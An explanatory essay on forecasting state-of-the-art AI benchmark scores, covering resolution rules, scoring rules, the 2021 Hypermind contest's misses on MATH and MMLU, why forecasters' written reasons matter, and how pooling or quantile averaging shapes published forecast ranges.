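# The reasoning behind forecasts of AI benchmark scores, and how to elicit it

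## What a benchmark forecast states and what it leaves out

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Humanity's Last Exam, for instance, has 2,500 questions on more than 100 academic subjects, and a system's score is the share it answers correctly. The state of the art is the best score reported on a benchmark by a given date. Several organisations now ask people to forecast the state of the art at a future date, such as the end of next year. They usually publish the middle answer with a range around it, for example 50% (40% to 60%).

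A forecast that gives only a number with a unit, a date and a margin of error leaves out the rationale, meaning the reasons the forecaster gives for the number, in writing or speech. The omission is easy to overlook because the number looks complete and will eventually be checked against the actual score. But people can arrive at the same number from largely unrelated premises.

### The question and its rules

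A benchmark question consists of a best score, a date and rules for finding the answer. Good Judgment Open's *What will be a model's highest score as of 18 December 2026* (2026) is a typical example from a public forecasting site, and concerns Humanity's Last Exam. The organisers told forecasters that Google's Gemini 3 Pro held the top score, 38.3%, at the start of February. They will stop taking forecasts on 17 December and, at about 5 p.m. Eastern Time the next day, read the answer off a public dashboard that the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, maintains. Settling a question by rules fixed in advance is called resolution. Forecasters divide their probability among seven bands of scores. Early on, the crowd had put 34% on a result between 50% and 55%, 45% on 55% to 65%, 21% on 65% to 75%, and nothing on the other bands.

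Readers tend to pay too little attention to the rules, even though one system can earn very different scores on the same test under different rules. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle environments that players must work out without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two headline results for the model. It scored 62.7% with standard test software, which let it carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% with software that also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests. A question about "the best score on ARC-AGI-3" that didn't specify the software would have two defensible answers, 37 points apart.

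Organisers try to close such gaps in advance. In *AI 2025 Forecasts*, Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) asked forecasters to predict the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software-engineering problems. They refused to count a reported 71.7% from OpenAI's o3 because the model had five attempts at each problem and the testers kept the best. They reasoned that a programmer repairing real software generally cannot use the hidden tests to find out which repair works. Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score by Dec 31*, a prediction market on very hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI, has longer rules. A system's computing may not cost more than a human would be paid to do the same work. If there is evidence that a model was trained on the problems, the resolver can adjust or disqualify its score. If Epoch AI issues an updated problem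 set of comparable difficulty, the question moves to the new set. Eli Lifland, one of the organisers of the 2025 survey, has the final say.

A forecast score combines several assumptions. A forecaster who says 60% may expect weaker systems than a colleague who says 75%, or may only expect the resolver to disqualify an expensive run. The forecast also depends on the score the forecaster starts from. Binksmith and colleagues told their respondents that the best score on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking-competition tasks, was 35%, unaware that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45%. A respondent who wrote "35% now, plus 30 points" instead of just "65%" would have let readers correct the total.

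### What the published figures mean

A forecaster's median is the value they think the result is equally likely to exceed or fall short of. Organisers use an aggregation rule to combine a group's forecasts into one figure, and a common rule is to take the median of the individual medians. If five forecasters give medians of 40, 45, 50, 60 and 80, the group's median is 50, whereas the average is 55. The crowd figure in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* is "the median of each forecaster's median prediction".

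A credible interval is the range within which one forecaster thinks the outcome will fall with a stated probability. An 80% interval from 40% to 65% leaves a 20% chance that the result falls outside it. The spread of medians instead measures how far apart different forecasters' central estimates are. If three forecasters give medians of 48%, 50% and 52%, the spread is 4 points, even if each of them privately thinks anything from 30% to 70% is plausible.

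A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply. Of a hundred predictions given an 80% probability, about eighty should come true; if only sixty do, the forecaster is overconfident. Calibration can't be judged from one question. In Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset*, a question about a broad multiple-choice test, the forecast had a median of 86.6% and quartiles of 85.6% and 87.9%. The result, 86.4%, fell between the quartiles. But quartiles enclose only half the probability, so even a well-calibrated forecaster should miss that range about half the time, and one hit is weak evidence of calibration. Superforecasters are generalists who have compiled a top record over many questions in forecasting tournaments.

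A proper scoring rule is a payment or score under which a forecaster does best by reporting what they believe. Take someone who thinks an event 70% likely, and charge them the square of the gap between their stated probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Reporting 70% costs them, on average,

$$0.7 \times 0.3^2 + 0.3 \times 0.7^2 = 0.21.$$

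Suppose a forecaster believes an event is 70% likely, and the penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Reporting 70% gives an average penalty of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for reporting 50% and 0.30 for reporting 100%, so the forecaster does best by being honest. If the penalty is the absolute difference instead, reporting 70% gives an average penalty of 0.42 and reporting 100% gives only 0.30, so the forecaster gains by exaggerating.

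Single-number forecasts have a similar problem. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, argued that whoever asks for one number must either announce the scoring method beforehand or name the feature of the forecaster's beliefs that they want, such as the mean. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance to a score of 40 and a 40% chance to a score of 90. The median of those beliefs is 40 and the mean is 60, so the best report is 40 if the organiser penalises the absolute size of the error and 60 if the organiser penalises its square. Two forecasters who both hold these beliefs can therefore publish numbers 20 points apart. *Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions* (2023) makes the same point about conflict forecasts, where beliefs about the outcome can be similarly lopsided. A forecaster who reported her mean would have reported her median had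 she known that the evaluators would use absolute error.

### Two forecasters who both say 50%

It is harder to notice when two forecasters give the same number for different reasons. Suppose a benchmark stands at 30%, and Ruth and Omar both predict 50% for next year. Ruth extends the past trend, a steady rise of 20 points a year. Omar thinks the score depends on whether a new training method works. He expects 65% if it does and 35% if it doesn't, considers the two equally likely, and reports the middle.

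Omar forecasts 50%, though he thinks the score will be either 35% or 65%, with equal probability. If the organisers penalise squared error, 50% is his best answer because it is the mean of the two. If they ask for a median, 50% is only a convention. He thinks the result is equally likely to fall above or below any figure between 35% and 65%, and his expected absolute error is 15 points whichever he names.

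Some months later the developers announce that the method works. Ruth stays at 50%, because past scores rose as people kept finding better methods, so her trend line already allows for another one. Omar moves to 65%, and he would have moved to 35% if the developers had announced a failure. Forecasters call the question of whether the method works a crux, because its answer would change someone's forecast. They also use the word for a question whose answer would narrow a disagreement between two people, but here the answer opens a 15-point gap between two people who had seemed to agree. Someone who knew only that both forecasts were 50% could not have predicted who would move, in which direction, or on what news.

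A fuller numerical answer would help somewhat. If the organisers had asked for 80% intervals, Ruth might have given 45% to 55%, while Omar would have had to give 35% to 65%, and readers would have seen that he was less sure. If they had asked for a probability distribution, Omar's would have had two peaks. But readers still wouldn't have known from either answer to watch for news about a training method. A third forecaster, with no theory and a general sense that anything could happen, might give the same 35% to 65% interval as Omar.

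Frequent revision is a better substitute. If a question stays open, Omar can change his answer after the announcement, and the published figure will change too, though readers won't know why. This works only if he is still paying attention. In a survey that takes answers once, his 50% stays published after he has stopped believing it.

### What readers can do with the reasons

The example points to three uses for a rationale, the most immediate of which is helping readers update their views. Luke Muehlhauser, in a guide to what he calls "reasoning transparency" for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, has the reader ask, "How should I update my view in response to this?" He recommends that authors indicate which considerations matter most to their conclusion, how confident they are in their major claims, what support they have, from careful examination of a study to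 a vague impression, and what could change their minds. Omar could have done much of this in two sentences: "65% if the new method works, 35% if not. The even odds are a guess; the 65% comes from a small published trial." A stranger could then revise the forecast without his help, knowing that the even odds are less well supported than the 65%.

The second use is finding the error when a forecast fails. If the method works and the year ends at 65%, Ruth and Omar have both missed by 15 points, and a ranking by distance from the outcome would put them level. Their reasons show that they missed in different ways. Ruth assumed a steady rate, which did not hold. Omar was right about what the method would do and unsure only whether it would succeed, which is a much smaller fault and perhaps none. If instead the method works and the score is exactly 50%, both get a perfect score in the ranking,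 but Omar was wrong, since he had said that success meant 65%. An organiser who collects only the numbers will not learn what went wrong in either case. This was roughly the situation after 2022, when the best score on MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, far exceeded the forecasts from a contest the year before.

People usually care about a benchmark because they want to know about some other test, or about work outside any test. If Ruth and Omar were asked about an image recognition benchmark, Ruth would have to look up another trend, because her 20 points a year applies only to the original test. Omar's view would carry over only as far as the training method helps with images, which may be not at all. A colleague who reached 50% by converting an overall index of AI capability into an expected score could repeat the conversion for every test that feeds the index. Anyone who wants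 to use a 50% forecast for a new purpose needs to know how the forecaster reached it.

A rationale can also mislead, because people may write down the reason that sounds best or reconstruct one after choosing a number by intuition. In his work on animal consciousness, Muehlhauser gave probabilities but cautioned that he had "limited introspective access to the reasons" behind them. The only protection is to check the reasons against what happens, as one checks the number.

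Near-term benchmark questions are attractive because they resolve within a year or so, and the reasoning can then be checked along with the score. Omar has in effect claimed that the method has an even chance of working, that the score will be 65% if it works, and that the score will be 35% if it fails. By the end of the year, anyone can look up whether the method worked and whether the score matched his prediction for that outcome. The reasoning behind a forecast for 2050 may be just as good, but much of it will stay untested for decades. Sometimes evidence about a forecast arrives before the resolution date. On the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026), a forecaster at METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, published predictions for the year on 14 January. The following month, the forecaster wrote that the ones about software engineering already felt "much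 too conservative".

A year's result still tests only part of a rationale. If the method works, nobody finds out whether 35% was the right probability of failure, and a single success cannot show whether even odds were sensible. Asking benchmark questions in batches helps. Binksmith and colleagues asked about five benchmarks with the same closing date, covering AI research, software engineering, cybersecurity, computer use and mathematics. If Omar had based all five answers on the training method, one year would show whether it moved the scores he expected it to move and no others.

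## The 2021 Hypermind contest: numbers without reasons

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, opened a contest to predict AI scores on four benchmarks. Forecasters entered through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities. For each benchmark, they gave probability distributions for the state-of-the-art score on 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool, spread over the four dates. Two more questions, about how much computing power different countries and organisations would use, brought the total prize money to $30,000. Open Philanthropy funded the work. Entries stayed open until the end of September, and 60 to 70 people answered a typical question.

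Steinhardt's group had released one of the four benchmarks, MATH, a set of competition problems for high-school students. A problem in this style would be to find how many positive integers below 1,000 are divisible by neither 5 nor 7 (686). MATH offers no answer options to choose from. MMLU, short for Massive Multitask Language Understanding, draws its multiple-choice questions from high-school, college and professional exams. A question in this style would be which of four glands is at fault in a patient with too little thyroid hormone and too much of the pituitary hormone that stimulates the thyroid (the thyroid). Guessing earns about 25% on MMLU and close to nothing on MATH, so scores on the two aren't comparable.

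The other two benchmarks test vision. Something Something v2 tests whether a system can recognise what is happening in a short video. The fourth benchmark measures how accurately a system classifies small pictures from CIFAR-10 into ten categories after an adversary has slightly altered them to mislead it.

### The MATH forecasts and Steinhardt's reaction

The best score on MATH was 6.9% when the contest opened. The Hypermind crowd predicted 12.7% for June 2022, 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025. The forecasts surprised Steinhardt, who wrote in a blog post that August that he had expected the test to stay hard for years. He said a system that solved more than half the problems would impress him, and he doubted that his own range for 2025 would have reached even 50%. He still assumed that the forecasters were right and raised his expectations for AI progress over the next four years,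 but he was "really curious how they got their numbers".

Steinhardt had no way to find out the forecasters' reasoning, and their numbers fit more than one explanation. They could have used a simple growth rule, since multiplying 6.9% by 1.66 every year gives about 11%, 19%, 32% and 52%. Or they could have expected MATH scores to stay near 10% without a breakthrough and jump to 70% with one. If they put the chance of a breakthrough by each date at about 5%, 18%, 35% and 70%, their average expected scores would be 13%, 21%, 31% and 52%. The crowd's range for 2025, roughly 40% to 60%, favours the growth rule, because forecasters who expected a score near either 10% or 70% would have put little probability there. But Steinhardt suspected that the platform had made the range artificially narrow.

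As with Ruth's trend line and Omar's training method, a forecaster would respond to news differently depending on which of the two stories they believed. Without knowing which one the crowd believed, Steinhardt could only decide whether to raise his general expectations. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who entered the contest and later co-organised the 2025 survey, thought Steinhardt was deferring too much to the crowd, given that anyone could enter. That was a reasonable objection to trusting an anonymous average, but here the crowd was closer to the truth than either of them.

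### The results in June 2022

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Where the result fell in the crowd's distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | far upper tail, outside the 90% interval |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | far upper tail, outside the 90% interval |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | above the centre, in a range the crowd thought possible |
| CIFAR-10, altered pictures | 70.4% | 66.6% | below the centre, in a range the crowd thought possible |

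The MATH result came from Minerva, a Google language model with extra training on mathematical text. Google announced it on 30 June 2022, the day the question closed, and Steinhardt heard that the timing was a coincidence. By his later account, the previous record was about 7%. The crowd's forecast of 12.7% was 38 points too low, but if the question had closed a day earlier, it would have been about 6 points too high, and commentators might have concluded that forecasters were too optimistic about AI and mathematics. In 2021, a forecaster who expected a jump but didn't know when it would come would have had good reason to put most of their probability on almost no change and some on a very high score.

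Two misses out of four is a poor result for 90% intervals. If the four questions were independent, a well-calibrated group would miss at least two only about 5% of the time. They weren't independent, since progress in language models raises scores on both MATH and MMLU, so the probability is higher and the evidence of overconfidence is somewhat weaker. But the size of the MATH miss is hard to explain as bad luck.

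Progress was faster than the crowd expected on all three tests of ability and slower on the one test of robustness. This worried Steinhardt because he regards robustness as a safety property. His interpretation rests on a single robustness benchmark and a miss of under 4 points. It would be stronger if the forecasters had explained why they expected 70.4%, because a failed bet on one technique would be weak evidence about safety research in general.

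### Testing the explanations

In *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*, a 2022 talk at a workshop on mathematical reasoning, Steinhardt said that progress on MATH had been much faster than predicted. The progress may have been hard to foresee, or the contest may have been a bad way to forecast it. Steinhardt and others have offered several explanations based on flaws in the contest.

Hypermind limited how wide a distribution a forecaster could enter. *Surprisingly-Popular Forecasting of Range Variables* (Servan-Schreiber and Balick, 2021) describes an earlier AI contest on the platform, in which each forecaster shaped a curve by choosing its peak, its standard deviation (its width) and its skew (how far it leans to one side). Lifland complained that the maximum standard deviation was arbitrary and varied from question to question, and that all his curves would have had much longer tails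 without it. A participant who commented on Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) also remembered a cap, and thought it had "massively constrained some predictions".

A curve with one peak, however wide, also can't express a belief that scores might jump. Take a forecaster who thinks there is an 85% chance that MATH will be at about 13% and a 15% chance that it will be at about 50%. A symmetrical bell curve with the same mean (18.6%) and standard deviation (13 points) gives only about a 2% chance to scores above 45%, when the forecaster believes the chance is 15%. Omar, with his even odds of 35% and 65%, would have had the same trouble. Lifland said he would have put more weight on high MATH scores if he could have combined several curves, as Metaculus allows.

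The cap on the standard deviation may account for the MMLU failure, where the forecast was 10 points off, but probably not for the MATH one. On MMLU, where Lifland had written "Why is the max SD so low???" in his notes, he gave a 40% chance that a better interface would have brought the result inside his 90% interval. On MATH he hadn't used the full width available, and he was about 90% sure that the result, 50.3%, would have been above his 95th percentile even with a better interface. However, Lifland was estimating what he would have forecast after he had seen the results, and nobody else published a comparable account.

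Another suggestion, from a later online discussion, is that the chart Steinhardt published may have shown only the forecasters' medians, so that its narrow range reflected agreement between forecasters and hid each one's uncertainty (the next section discusses this confusion in general). Hypermind's method makes this unlikely to be literally true. According to Servan-Schreiber and Balick, the platform divided the range of possible scores into hundreds of narrow bins and added up everyone's probabilities in each bin, which uses each forecaster's full distribution. It then gave more weight to the bins that were more popular than the forecasters had predicted. Hypermind may have changed the method for Steinhardt's contest, but Steinhardt also compared the results with full distributions.

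The suggestion is still partly right, because a tight cap on each forecaster's standard deviation makes a chart of whole distributions look much like a chart of central estimates. When an organiser adds up curves in this way, the variance of the pooled curve (the square of its standard deviation) is the average variance of the individual curves plus the variance of their means. Suppose the forecasters' means have a standard deviation of 5 points, and each forecaster would like to enter a curve with a standard deviation of 12. The pooled curve would have a standard deviation of 13. If the platform limits everyone to 3 points, that falls to 5.8, barely more than the 5 points that come from disagreement between the forecasters.

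Readers in 2021 also could not tell whether the central forecast was a mean or a median. Hypermind's single figure in the earlier contest was a mean, while Steinhardt described the 52% forecast for 2025 as a median. The two can be many points apart when a distribution is lopsided, as in Gneiting's argument about point forecasts.

Low pay is a plausible explanation for careless forecasts, since it would have given participants little reason to research the questions. Steinhardt calculated that the average participant stood to earn about $80 per benchmark, or $20 for each date. The incentive was weaker for the June 2022 forecasts, because the contest reserved most of its money for later years. The 2022 prizes totaled $3,000. If that was split equally among the six questions, each had $500 to divide among 60 to 70 people, or about $8 per person.

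Steinhardt had a partial test of this explanation and of the cap. He had separately paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record and an interest in AI, to predict the best MATH score in 2026. Samotsvety worked in Elicit, a tool that let them draw any distribution they liked. Minerva's 2022 score of 50.3% was at about the 75th percentile of their 2026 forecast, so they gave only about a 25% chance to a higher score four years later. Steinhardt inferred that the same score would have been much further into the tail of a forecast for 2022.

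If 50.3% was Samotsvety's 75th percentile for 2026, their median must have been lower. The poorly paid Hypermind crowd's central estimate was already 52% for 2025, so Samotsvety's better pay, better tool and careful selection did not produce a higher forecast. This is good evidence that most of the error on MATH came from forecasters' beliefs about the benchmark rather than their working conditions. Samotsvety's and Lifland's forecasts aren't independent evidence, however, because Lifland belonged to Samotsvety and may have shared its members' assumptions.

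The participant who remembered the cap also suspected that Hypermind lowered uninformed forecasters' predictions by plotting the current score beside the question. This would be anchoring, in which people start from a number they are shown and adjust too little from it. Anchoring would fit a forecast of 12.7% when the display showed 6.9%. It fits less well with the 52% forecast for 2025, more than seven times the displayed score, or with the altered pictures, where the crowd expected more progress than occurred. A careful forecaster should start from the current score anyway, so the complaint must be that people adjusted too little, and we can't tell whether they did from their forecasts alone.

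The crowd may have lacked skill. Steinhardt later said that the forecasters he got "seemed not super good at AI questions" or weren't trying hard enough, and in his 2023 comparison of several groups the Hypermind forecasters did worst. But he doubted that researchers would have done better in 2021. He had expected less progress than the crowd did, even though he had helped create MATH, and when his group released the dataset at least one person called it pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. Steinhardt acknowledged that this is thin evidence about researchers in general, since none of them had registered predictions. Even Lifland, an experienced forecaster who ranked first on the leaderboard of the forecasting site INFER and ninth on that of Metaculus, came 70th of 146 in the Hypermind contest's 2022 rankings.

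### What Lifland's notes reveal

Lifland was one of the few participants who published their reasoning. In September 2021 he posted his forecasts with short comments and linked to a longer document from each question page. He expected slower progress than the crowd did on every question about the speed of AI.

The notes support some forecasts better than others. The crowd seemed to think that the largest training runs would keep doubling in size about every three and a half months. He was less sure, because companies would soon reach the limit of what they could spend on one experiment, an argument that readers could check against company budgets. He offered much less on MATH. He was sceptical of the crowd's projection for 2025 because the dataset seemed extremely challenging and the best score was only 6.9%. He was also more pessimistic than the crowd about MMLU, though by a smaller margin.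 The best MMLU score at the time was 49.8%.

Lifland's reason, "It seems extremely challenging", doesn't address how systems might improve. The notes don't estimate how much a larger model or extra training on mathematics might help. The comment is still useful in retrospect because it shows where the forecast went wrong. Lifland judged how hard the problems were for a person, or for the models of the day, but didn't ask how much work developers had put into solving them so far.

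He made much the same diagnosis in July 2022, when he reviewed his forecasting record and called his MATH prediction "quite poor". He had underestimated how many easy improvements remained after GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, set off a surge of interest in the field. He had also paid too little attention to how fast scores tend to rise on new language benchmarks. On SuperGLUE, an earlier test of language understanding, systems overtook the human score in about a year and a half. A reader of Steinhardt's results gave the example of Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where the best score rose from 7.3% in the paper that introduced it to 49% within a year. The same reader noted that in 2021 researchers had tried only a couple of models on MATH and had not yet prompted them to work through problems in steps. An early score from so few attempts is weak evidence of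 how high scores can go, and that alone was a reason for a much wider forecast.

The reader conceded that these points are obvious in hindsight. But a forecaster in 2021 could have looked up the history of earlier benchmarks, and if one person had written "new language benchmarks often jump by 40 points in a year" on the question page, others could have used it. Lifland moved his median date for an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad from 2047 to 2033. He did not conclude that forecasters always underestimate AI progress, and pointed to an earlier analysis of Metaculus' AI questions that had found weak evidence of the opposite error.

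Few other forecasters explained their predictions, which Lifland blamed on the prizes. The pool was fixed, so anyone who posted a good argument would help competitors win money at their own expense. He had felt the same incentive to keep quiet on other platforms, where he noticed that the crowd moved toward his number whenever he shared his reasoning. In an AI tournament on Metaculus, nobody commented until the organisers required three comments from each person, and the comments people then wrote were very brief and had little in them. Hypermind's contest paid for accuracy in a way that discouraged the explanations Steinhardt wanted, a problem he had noticed in his first post.

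### What reasons could have settled in 2021

Organisers could have checked some of the competing explanations during the contest. A comment box under each forecast would have brought in complaints like Lifland's about the maximum width within days, while Hypermind could still have raised the limit. Organisers would also have learned whether the people who entered narrow curves really held narrow beliefs, which nobody can now tell from the data.

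Anchoring and low effort would have been nearly as easy to detect. A forecaster who writes "7% now, so perhaps 12% next year" has shown the organisers that the forecast started from the current score. One who discusses what happened to scores on earlier benchmarks, or lists the laboratories likely to try the problem, has evidently spent some time on it. Short comments wouldn't prove laziness, since a busy expert may write only a line. But if none of sixty comments had mentioned a method of improving the score, Steinhardt would have had reason not to raise his expectations on the crowd's authority alone.

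The forecasters' reasons would also have shown how the crowd got from 7% to 52%, which was his question. If most forecasters had used a growth rule, he could have asked whether growth rules had worked on earlier tests. If a minority expected someone to train a large model on mathematical text, he could have asked them how high the score would go and how soon, and watched for the attempt. When Google announced Minerva, he would then have known whether the crowd had failed to think of such a model, thought of it but given it low odds, or underestimated its score. The 38-point error alone was compatible with all three explanations.

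Other explanations did not depend on forecasters' reasons. Hypermind could have stated beside the chart whether the published curve contained whole distributions and whether its headline figure was a mean or a median, since both were facts about its software. And no comment written in 2021 could have shown that MATH was easier for language models than it looked, because someone had to train the model to find that out.

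### MATH after 2022

By June 2022, the best score was within 2 points of what the crowd had expected for June 2025. The forecasts for later dates were no more accurate. The crowd had expected 21% in June 2023, but the best score by then was 69.6%, according to *AI forecasting two years in*. A paper that August reported 84.3% for GPT-4 with a tool for writing and running code, and readers of Steinhardt's post argued over whether to count it. One objected that code lets a system try a thousand possible answers in turn, which no longer tests problem-solving, and that the human contestants used for comparison had worked without calculators. Another thought that tools should count, since people will use AI systems with tools attached.

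The question soon mattered less. Metaculus' *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021), which closed on 1 January 2025, resolved at 94.8%, almost 43 points above the Hypermind crowd's prediction for June 2025. Testers have since largely turned to a subset of 500 problems. As of 9 January 2026, the top three models in Vals AI's *MATH 500* (2026), a public ranking, scored 96.4%, 96.2% and 96.0%, each one problem apart. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models.

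## What a narrow range around a median can mean

The Hypermind crowd's median forecast for MATH in 2025 was 52%, with a range of roughly 40% to 60%. A reader might take this range to mean that each forecaster was fairly sure of the score, that the forecasters agreed, or that the organiser's combined forecast was narrow. Any of these can be true without the others, and organisers publish figures for all three as "the range".

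### Three ranges from one survey

Besides one forecaster's credible interval and the spread of medians, organisers sometimes publish the interval of the aggregate, which is the single distribution they build from everybody's forecasts. Its width depends on how they combine the forecasts as well as on the forecasts themselves.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts that reports all three. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's first surveys of 339 experts from computer science, industry, economics and policy. One question asked for the best score on the three easier tiers of FrontierMath, and each expert gave a median and two quartiles for each date.

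| End of | Median expert's forecast | Middle half of the experts' medians | Median lower quartile to median upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 31% | 27.3% to 37.5% | 23.3% to 41.3% |
| 2027 | 55% | 41.3% to 70% | 38% to 70% |
| 2030 | 75% | 60% to 90% | 51.6% to 93% |

For the end of 2025, half of the experts' medians lay in a band 10 points wide, but each expert's own quartiles were typically about 18 points apart. Someone who saw only the band of medians could easily think the panel was surer than it was, and Murphy and colleagues warn under their charts that such bands "are not confidence intervals". The last column doesn't show any one expert's interval either, because the median lower quartile and the median upper quartile can come from different people.

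Another question asked what share of American work hours generative AI will assist in 2030. The median forecast was 18%. The middle half of the forecasters' medians ran from 9% to 30%, and the median first and third quartiles were 9% and 28%. The middle half of the combined distribution was wider than both ranges, running from 7.3% to 34.6%.

### Adding uncertainty to disagreement

The combined range is wider because it includes each expert's uncertainty and also the differences between experts. Murphy and colleagues fitted a curve to each expert's three numbers and then averaged the probabilities, a method called a linear pool. Drawing a score from a pool with equal weights is like picking a forecaster at random and then drawing a score from that person's distribution. The distance from the score to the group's mean is the distance from the score to the chosen forecaster's mean, plus the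 distance from there to the group's mean. Squaring this sum and averaging over all draws gives

$$\sigma_{\text{pool}}^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\mu_i-\bar{\mu})^2,$$

where forecaster $i$ has mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$, and $\bar{\mu}$ is the average of the means. The cross term vanishes because each forecaster's draws average out to that forecaster's own mean. Statisticians call this equation the law of total variance.

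If the three forecasters with medians of 48, 50 and 52 each have a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15, the average individual variance is 225. The variance of the means is (4 + 0 + 4)/3, or about 2.7. Adding the two gives a pooled variance of 227.7 and a pooled standard deviation of 15.1. About 80% of a bell curve lies within 1.28 standard deviations of its centre, so the pooled 80% interval is about 31 to 69.

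A chart of the medians would show a range of 48 to 52. If the score came in at 65, readers would think the forecasters had failed badly, although the middle forecaster had given a 16% chance to a score of 65 or more. The chart shows only the disagreement between forecasters, which is about 1% of the total variance here.

Many surveys collect only single-number forecasts, so economists have often wanted to use disagreement among forecasters as a stand-in for uncertainty. Rich and Tracy (2018), in *A Closer Look at the Behavior of Uncertainty and Disagreement*, tested this with the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, who give both single numbers and distributions for growth, inflation and unemployment. They found that the relationship between disagreement and individual uncertainty was too weak to matter, in both calm and volatile periods. Uncertainty depended mostly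 on who was answering, while disagreement rose and fell over time. *Measuring Uncertainty of a Combined Forecast and Some Tests for Forecaster Heterogeneity* argues that policy makers who rely on an average forecast should judge its uncertainty by the average of the individual variances, which is larger than the variance of the average.

Across all the questions that let experts on the panel express uncertainty, uncertainty within experts made up 49% of the variation and disagreement between them made up 51%. The split varied by question and date. For AI-assisted work hours, the standard deviation of the pooled distribution grew from 5.7 points for 2025 to 22 points for 2030, and the share of variation from uncertainty within experts fell from 65% to 53%. By the formula, disagreement alone had a standard deviation of about 3 points for 2025 and 15 points for 2030. These splits are approximate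 because Murphy and colleagues had only a median and quartiles from each expert and had to extrapolate the tails.

An organiser can sometimes find the source of the disagreement. According to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), experts who disagree about AI's economic effects differ mainly over what highly capable systems would do to the economy, and less over how fast AI will progress. For a benchmark, an organiser could similarly separate people who doubt that Omar's training method will work from people who doubt that it would bring the score to 65%. The questionnaire would have to cover the parts of the forecast as well as the total.

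### Two camps and one narrow forecast

Averaging quantiles can also remove forecasters' disagreement from a published range. Suppose one forecaster expects a score of 30 and another expects 70, each with a standard deviation of 5. The organiser averages the scores at matching percentiles of the two distributions. The 10th percentiles are 23.6 and 63.6, which average 43.6. The 90th percentiles are 36.4 and 76.4, which average 56.4. The published forecast is 50, with an 80% interval of about 44 to 56.

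Each forecaster gives this range a probability of only about 0.3%. If the organiser averages their probabilities instead, the combined curve has peaks at 30 and 70, with almost nothing between them. Its standard deviation is the square root of 25 + 400, or 20.6, and its 80% interval runs from about 26 to 74. Even that interval is misleading, because a reader would probably guess from it that 50 is the most likely score. Only a picture of the whole curve would prevent this mistake.

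*Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) explains why the gap between the forecasters has no effect on the averaged quantiles. If their curves have the same shape and differ only in centre and width, the averaged curve has that shape too, with the average centre and the average width. Two forecasters centred at 49 and 51, or at 10 and 90, would therefore have produced the same interval of 44 to 56.

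Taking medians can instead leave only the larger camp's forecast. Suppose 11 forecasters expect 30 and 10 expect 70, again with standard deviations of 5. The median of the medians is 30, and the medians of the 10th and 90th percentiles are 23.6 and 36.4, all the same as in the larger camp's forecast. If one forecaster in that camp switched to the other, the published median would jump by 40 points.

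### Which average to use

Statisticians have good reasons to hesitate before recommending that organisers always average probabilities. In *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013) proved that averaging quantiles gives a forecast with the same mean as averaging probabilities, but always with a lower variance. They then compared the two methods on forecasts of growth and inflation from the American Survey of Professional Forecasters, and found that the quantile average did better both when the probability average was too narrow and when it was too wide.

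The case for the narrower method is strongest when the individual forecasters are well calibrated. For any outcome, the average squared error of the individuals equals the squared error of their average plus the variance of their means:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\mu_i-y)^2 = (\bar{\mu}-y)^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\mu_i-\bar{\mu})^2.$$

Suppose every forecaster gives a standard deviation of 10 and is well calibrated, so that their squared errors average 100 over many questions. If the variance of their means is 36, the squared error of the group's average is 100 − 36 = 64, so its correct standard deviation is 8. Averaging their probability distributions instead gives a variance of 100 + 36 = 136, or a standard deviation of 11.7. This variance is too high by 72, which is twice the variance of their means.

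*A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) has the general result, with the same factor of two. The equation also shows that more disagreement makes the pool more accurate if the individuals' errors stay the same. Averaging quantiles would give a standard deviation of 10, which is closer to 8 but still too wide. The paper likewise finds that this method is better calibrated than the pool but still not well calibrated. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) recommends narrowing each expert's curve by a common factor before pooling, but adds that the ordinary pool can suit overconfident experts.

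The evidence against averaging quantiles comes from such experts. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence*, reanalysed 49 studies that collected expert judgments. Quantile averaging gave the most informative forecasts, but they were less statistically accurate. In 28 of the studies, a test at the 5% level would reject the hypothesis that the combined forecast was statistically accurate. When Cooke weighted experts by their past performance, the number fell to 3.

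His results and those from the economic survey are compatible if the economists' ranges were better calibrated than the ranges in his studies. The choice of measure may also matter, because Cooke's test measures accuracy alone, while the usual scores for a distribution also reward narrowness. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) proposes a compromise between averaging probabilities and averaging quantiles. If an organiser draws each forecast as a rising curve of cumulative probability, the first method averages the curves vertically and the second averages them horizontally. Averaging along a slanted line gives results in between, and an organiser with a record of past forecasts could look for the slant that would have worked best.

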